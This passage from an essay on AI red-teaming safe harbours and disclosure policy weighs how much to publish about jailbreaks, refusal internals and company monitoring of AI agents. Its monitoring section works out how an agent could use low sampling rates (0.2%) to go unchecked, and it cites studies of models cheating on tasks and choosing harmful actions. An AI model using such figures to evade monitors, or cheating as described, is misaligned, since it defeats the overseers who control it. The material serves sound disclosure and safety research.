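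### Whether a safe harbour gives attackers an excuse

Companies could reasonably worry that an attacker caught extracting dangerous information will claim to be a researcher. Software companies faced the same problem and usually made protection depend on what people did, not on the motives they claimed. Someone who steals customer data or demands payment before revealing a flaw loses the protection. HackerOne's text lists both as examples of conduct that may not qualify.

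The record in software is reassuring. The Justice Department's policy has been in place since 2022, and CyberScoop quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, as saying that it gave researchers the "comfort" to do their testing. HackerOne has an interest in that view because it sells services to companies that work with such researchers. The copyright proceeding is better evidence. Opponents had until late September 2026 to object to renewing the security research exemption, and nobody made a strong enough case to stop the Copyright Office from recommending renewal. If attackers had often used the exemption as legal cover, somebody would probably have said so.

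A software researcher can usually prove that a vulnerability exists without taking any data, but a successful jailbreak of an AI model may produce the dangerous information itself. An attacker could obtain instructions for a weapon, report the jailbreak properly the next day and still keep a copy of the instructions, and judging the attacker's conduct afterwards would not undo that.

This objection is much stronger against the technical safe harbour than against the legal one. The threat of a lawsuit probably does little to deter someone planning an attack with a weapon, so a promise not to sue honest researchers gives up little. Suspending an account, however, can interrupt an attacker. For the most dangerous subjects, a company should therefore be free to suspend an account first and review the decision quickly afterwards, unless a trusted organisation has approved the researcher in advance.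 Researchers can often test the same safeguard with a harmless secret, as in the quiz chatbot example. For bias, misinformation and most other subjects, the answers are far less dangerous, so the case for automatic suspension is weak.

### What to check and record before starting

1. Identify every company involved, including the supplier of the underlying model. HackerOne's text states that an adopter cannot authorise tests of someone else's system, so the researcher may need permission from each company.
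2. Save dated copies of the terms of service, usage policy and disclosure policy. Check whether they cover the kind of flaw in question, who judges good faith and when the researcher may publish.
3. Ask the company in writing about anything unclear, and keep the reply. No reply does not count as permission.
4. Check the method. Sending unusual prompts from one's own account carries much less legal risk than breaking encryption or using someone else's login, either of which calls for a lawyer's advice first.
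5. Check whether the output could be illegal to produce or possess. If so, find another way to test the safeguard or get official authorisation.
6. Prepare for a ban. Export any work stored in the account, and find out whether colleagues would lose access too.
7. Write a short dated plan that gives the purpose of the test, the systems involved, the number of attempts, what would make the researcher stop and who will receive the results. Keep a log of every session and note any departure from the plan when it happens, because an explanation written after a suspension will be less convincing.

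## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

Reviewers who have permission to publish a finding must still decide how much detail to include. An exact description of a flaw lets other researchers check the claim and helps other companies fix the same problem, but it also helps attackers exploit the flaw. Soldiers, programmers and AI researchers have made different choices about how much to disclose, mostly because they were defending different things.

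### When secrecy helps

Kerckhoffs (1883), in *La cryptographie militaire*, set six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. This requirement covered the tables, code books and machines. The key stayed secret, and the users had to be able to change it. Kerckhoffs reasoned that if many officers carry a secret code book, the enemy may capture a copy in any battle. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

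The principle is that designers should assume the enemy knows the design. It does not require anyone to publish every weakness, and it works best when there is a key to change. A chatbot filter often has nothing like a key, so once people learn which wording gets past it, the developer has to build a better filter.

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, asked why armies hide their defences when many programmers publish theirs. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but the next one sees the hole and walks round it. Attackers can probe most software many times with little effort and tell one another what they learn, so hidden defences soon stop working. But an intruder can pass a hidden camera repeatedly and learn nothing. Swire therefore expected secrecy to remain more useful for surveillance than for other computer defences.

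A later paper by Swire, which the Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, sorts disclosures by how much they help each side:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: publishing changes little | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |

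Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against copying the habits of software security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and installs automatically. Many misuses of AI have no such remedy. For example, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software patch can change people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

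Their argument is mostly about people using AI against society. It applies less to a flaw in a model that runs only on its developer's servers, where one new filter can protect every user. It applies strongly to open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies.

Full disclosure has drawbacks even in software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks on software flaws spread faster and reached more of the possible targets after full disclosure than after limited disclosure.

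### Five questions to ask of a finding

1. **Who could use it?** Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Publication helps these people most. A paper, working code and a trained model each help a different group, so a researcher can publish one and withhold another.
2. **Would they find it anyway?** If attackers already have the method, secrecy mainly keeps it from defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what rule they would like the whole field to follow.
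3. **Can anyone fix the flaw, and how fast?** A warning about a problem with no remedy may help only attackers.
4. **Who must know to protect themselves?** Sometimes a few companies can protect everyone, and a private message is enough. If the researcher can't identify all the people at risk, only a public warning will reach them.
5. **Can readers believe the claim without the detail?** Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only the effects on security. An outside review also has to give the public grounds for trusting or distrusting a company, and an unsupported verdict does this badly.

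### A worked comparison

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in an open-weight model. Many businesses run copies, and the researcher cannot find them all. The researcher could publish a full report that includes the working prompt, a redacted report that describes the general method and gives the success rate, or a notice that discloses only that a serious jailbreak exists.

In this invented example, two attackers already know the jailbreak. The redacted report would lead three more to it, and full publication would lead 48 more. The businesses would take two weeks to add a filter after full publication and four weeks after the redacted report. After a bare notice they would take 20 weeks, because most would not know what to look for. Each attacker does the same amount of harm each week until the filters are in place, so total harm is proportional to the number of attackers multiplied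 by the number of weeks.

| Attackers who already know | Full publication | Redacted report | Bare notice | Least harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 × 2 = 96 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 0 × 20 = 0 | Bare notice |
| 2 | 50 × 2 = 100 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 20 = 40 | Redacted report |
| 60 | 108 × 2 = 216 | 63 × 4 = 252 | 60 × 20 = 1,200 | Full publication |

The best choice depends on how many attackers already know about the attack. If none do, the bare notice is best. If one to 41 do, the redacted report is best. Full publication is equally good at 42 and better above that. A researcher can get some idea of this number by searching public forums and asking hosting companies to check their logs for the same attack.

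The best choice also depends on the repair times. If the flaw took a year to fix whatever the researcher published, the totals with two attackers would be 2,600 for full publication, 260 for the redacted report and 104 for the bare notice, so the bare notice would be best. The redacted report is better than the bare notice only if it cuts the repair time from 20 weeks to less than eight. Full publication would have to produce a fix within three days to be better than the redacted report.

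The calculation leaves out the fifth question. A company can easily dismiss a bare notice, and readers have little reason to believe such a notice, so a researcher might reasonably choose the redacted report even when the totals slightly favour the notice.

### A prompt that defeats safeguards

Anyone who can type can use a working jailbreak, so the Goldilocks zone includes people with almost no skill, some of whom are dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks.

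Skilled attackers may not need help finding jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple public techniques. A report can safely confirm that jailbreaks exist, because this is already known. The exact combination is still worth withholding, because publishing it would save an unskilled attacker the search.

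A developer can usually block a reported jailbreak, at least partly. Businesses that build on the model need to know about it so they can add their own checks, and governments may need to know how serious it is. Knowing the exact prompt does little to help ordinary chatbot users protect themselves.

The hardest question is whether readers can believe a claim when the prompt behind it is withheld. Cattell and colleagues point out that once a company fixes a model on its own servers, nobody can reproduce the problem. A researcher who plans to withhold the prompt should therefore ask a third party to run it before the fix and confirm the success rate. The researcher can also publish a hash of the prompt, which is a short fingerprint computed from its text. If the prompt comes out later, anyone can use the hash to check that the text is the original, although the hash does not show that the prompt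 worked.

The first report should name the affected models, the kind of harm and the success rate. Reviewers can publish the general method once the company has repaired the filter. They should keep the harmful replies private even then, because weapon instructions are just as dangerous after the repair.

### A discovery about internal representations

Suppose a researcher works out which part of a model's computation makes it refuse dangerous requests. The developer could use this knowledge to strengthen the refusals or to check that later training has not weakened them, but someone else could use it to remove them.

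Only someone who can change the model's weights or activations can use the knowledge directly. A customer who only sends messages cannot do that, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can. For a closed model, the main worry is someone who steals the weights or a hostile employee.

People who want to strip the safeguards from an open model already have ways to do it. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that developers have struggled to make safety training withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. A new discovery about internals therefore adds less danger than it seems to, unless it makes removing safeguards much easier or less damaging to the model's other abilities.

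The case for publishing is also stronger here than for a jailbreak. Researchers can easily misread activations, and other scientists need the method to find such mistakes. Outside reviewers need it to test whether a model behaves well only because it recognises tests. A sensible compromise is to publish the method and demonstrate it on an older open model, but withhold ready-made tools and altered copies of the most capable models. An expert could still rebuild the tools, so withholding them mainly keeps them from people with less skill.

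Developers can also reduce the risk by leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data, so that a model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal when its safeguards fail. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that, for models with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering made training about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching the unwanted subject, and that the effect grew with training compute. Filtering could eventually let researchers publish more about models' internals, but it doesn't remove dangerous knowledge from models already in circulation.

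### A description of a company's monitoring

Monitoring is the closest of the three to Swire's hidden camera. Anthropic has monitors that read its AI agents' work afterwards, so an agent may learn nothing from getting past them. A monitor that blocks an action is more like the pit, because the blocked agent finds out where the monitor is.

According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that one monitor checked 25% of the important actions taken by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. The company also disclosed that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring, but withheld the details to keep them out of search engines and training data.

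Kerckhoffs's principle helps explain why this was a good division. If a monitor checks a random 25% of actions, an agent that misbehaves ten times has only about a 6% chance of avoiding every check, even if it knows the rate. The random selection serves as the secret key. At 0.2%, the agent has a 98% chance of avoiding every check. Publishing that figure helps an agent choose where to misbehave, but readers also learn that a lack of alerts there means almost nothing. The commentary notes that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred where the rate was 0.2%. The company can fix a low rate by checking more actions. A description of how to switch the monitor off is much less useful to readers than the rate is, and much more useful to an attacker.

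Attackers may also use a detailed description of an audit to practise against it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that if such practice gives attackers a large advantage, companies should restrict some details to a few people.

### Whether later models learn from published safety details

In this case the attacker might be a model that has read the report. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) argued that exact testing and red-teaming protocols might be too sensitive to show even to trusted AI systems. Text about misbehaving AI might make a model more inclined to misbehave. A separate worry is that text about safeguards might teach a model to get around them.

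Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the first worry directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI, then described situations to the models and asked them to choose between a good action and a harmful one. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action before any safety training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Situations like those in the added text | Other situations |
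|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

These results suggest that what people write about AI affects how models behave. They are a weak argument against publishing, though, because adding good examples worked much better than filtering out bad ones. The extra text about bad behaviour made no difference in the other situations. After further training, the model trained on that text chose harmful actions less often than the model trained on the ordinary mix.

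OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested some of the same text on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The text affected answers to similar multiple-choice questions. But after reasoning training, the models performed about the same on average in more realistic tests of AI agents, whether they had been trained on text about good behaviour, bad behaviour or neither. OpenAI tested only one kind of text and calls the results preliminary.

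The amount of text also matters. *Consider keeping your threat models private* describes an Anthropic experiment in which documents about AI models cheating on tasks roughly doubled the rate of cheating in the largest model tested. Most of the increase came within the first 59 million tokens. At 500 words a page, Anthropic's 186-page August report would be about 120,000 tokens, so nearly 500 such reports would be needed to reach 59 million. Anthropic's ordinary later training cancelled the increase in cheating.

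None of these experiments tested the second worry, that a model might need only one clear account of how to disable a monitor. This worry is the more relevant one for a description of monitoring. Models do sometimes pick up details of particular tests. For example, Anthropic noticed that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes repeated invented details from the company's own published experiment on misaligned AI. An agent with internet access could also look up the description while working, even if its training data didn't include it.

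Authors can add a code to a document to ask developers to leave it out of training, but this works only if every developer filters it correctly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude, in a review of Anthropic's August report, noted that one of the company's methods for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data.

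Reviewers therefore have good reason to withhold working instructions for evading a monitor, but little reason to withhold that a model misbehaved or that its monitoring was weak. *Consider keeping your threat models private* similarly recommends keeping a danger private only if it is new, hard to think of or especially terrible.

### The case against withholding

Secrecy can protect a bad defence from criticism. Kerckhoffs describes a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away. A staff officer deciphered it in a few hours without the key, so an enemy expert could presumably have broken the cipher the ministry relied on just as fast.

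*The Non-Security of Secrecy*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, says that software companies used to deny flaws and leave them unfixed until researchers began publishing them routinely. Meanwhile, customers bought the products believing they were secure. The essay also argues that secrecy stops people from assessing their own risks. A hospital choosing between two AI models, for example, cannot compare their safeguards if both companies withhold the failure rates.

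Swire expected companies with market power to hide more than is good for society, and government agencies to have strong incentives to do the same.

In a recent example, Anthropic removed an entire incident from its August report. Claude, in its review, judged the incident to be among the most informative about the model's alignment. It argued that Anthropic could have published a less specific version and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Claude is Anthropic's own product and hardly an independent reviewer, but Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. Removing the whole incident went further than the security argument for redaction usually requires, because a general account can leave out the method and still describe what the model did.

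Withholding details also prevents replication. If a reviewer reports that a monitor caught 90% of planted attacks but describes none of them, nobody else can tell whether the attacks were hard to catch. Readers then have to trust the reviewer as well as the company. This objection is strongest for findings about internals, where replication matters most, and weakest for a working jailbreak, which a third party can test in private.

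### Ways to limit what redaction can hide

| Method | What it gives readers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A reason for each cut | A claim they can question | The company chooses the label |
| A trusted reader with the full text | An outside opinion on whether the cuts matter | One more party that could leak, and one more to trust |
| Delayed release | The evidence itself | It may come too late, or before everyone has a fix |

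Anthropic says it redacts text from its risk reports if publishing it would increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Both grounds are reasonable, but readers need to know which one applies to each cut and what the missing passage is about. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", without giving its subject.

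Publishing more detail would sometimes do harm. The August report lists ten controls that protect the model's weights and says it has removed caveats about six of them, without identifying which. Naming them would point thieves to the weaker controls. A trusted reader with access to the caveats could instead tell the public whether they are serious.

METR has reviewed cuts for Anthropic, judging whether each was justified and whether it mattered to the conclusions. METR also withheld material from its own report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was removed, which included longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of the assurances METR had requested from OpenAI, and said that none of the cuts affected the conclusions. Such a list takes a few lines and reveals almost nothing useful to an attacker.

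Anthropic gives the redacted text to its stress-testing team and to technical employees more broadly. Many of them could notice a misleading cut. But Kerckhoffs's warning about code books also applies here, because a secret shared by so many people may eventually get out. The company should fix the weakness being kept secret before it does.

Delayed release works best when the delay has a purpose and an end date. It achieves little if other people can repeat the work before defenders have prepared. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would hold back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, then released them in stages. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding the model was futile.

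For a closed model, the waiting period can end soon after the developer confirms a fix. For a monitoring system, it can end when the company replaces that system. Swire similarly points out that an old map of the pits is worthless if the defender moves them between attacks. Publishing details of a retired monitor could therefore give researchers a lot to study at little risk, as long as the new one does not share its weaknesses.

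Deciding what to publish is harder for open-weight models. In the worked comparison, suppose the researcher issues the redacted report and then publishes the working prompt four weeks later, when 95% of copies have the new filter. The prompt brings in 45 more attackers, each able to do 5% of the original harm, which adds 2.25 attacker-weeks of harm every week. In about nine weeks, the late release would do as much damage as the flaw did before the fix. The researcher should publish the general method and the test results on the agreed date, but give the exact prompt only to researchers who need it to check the work.
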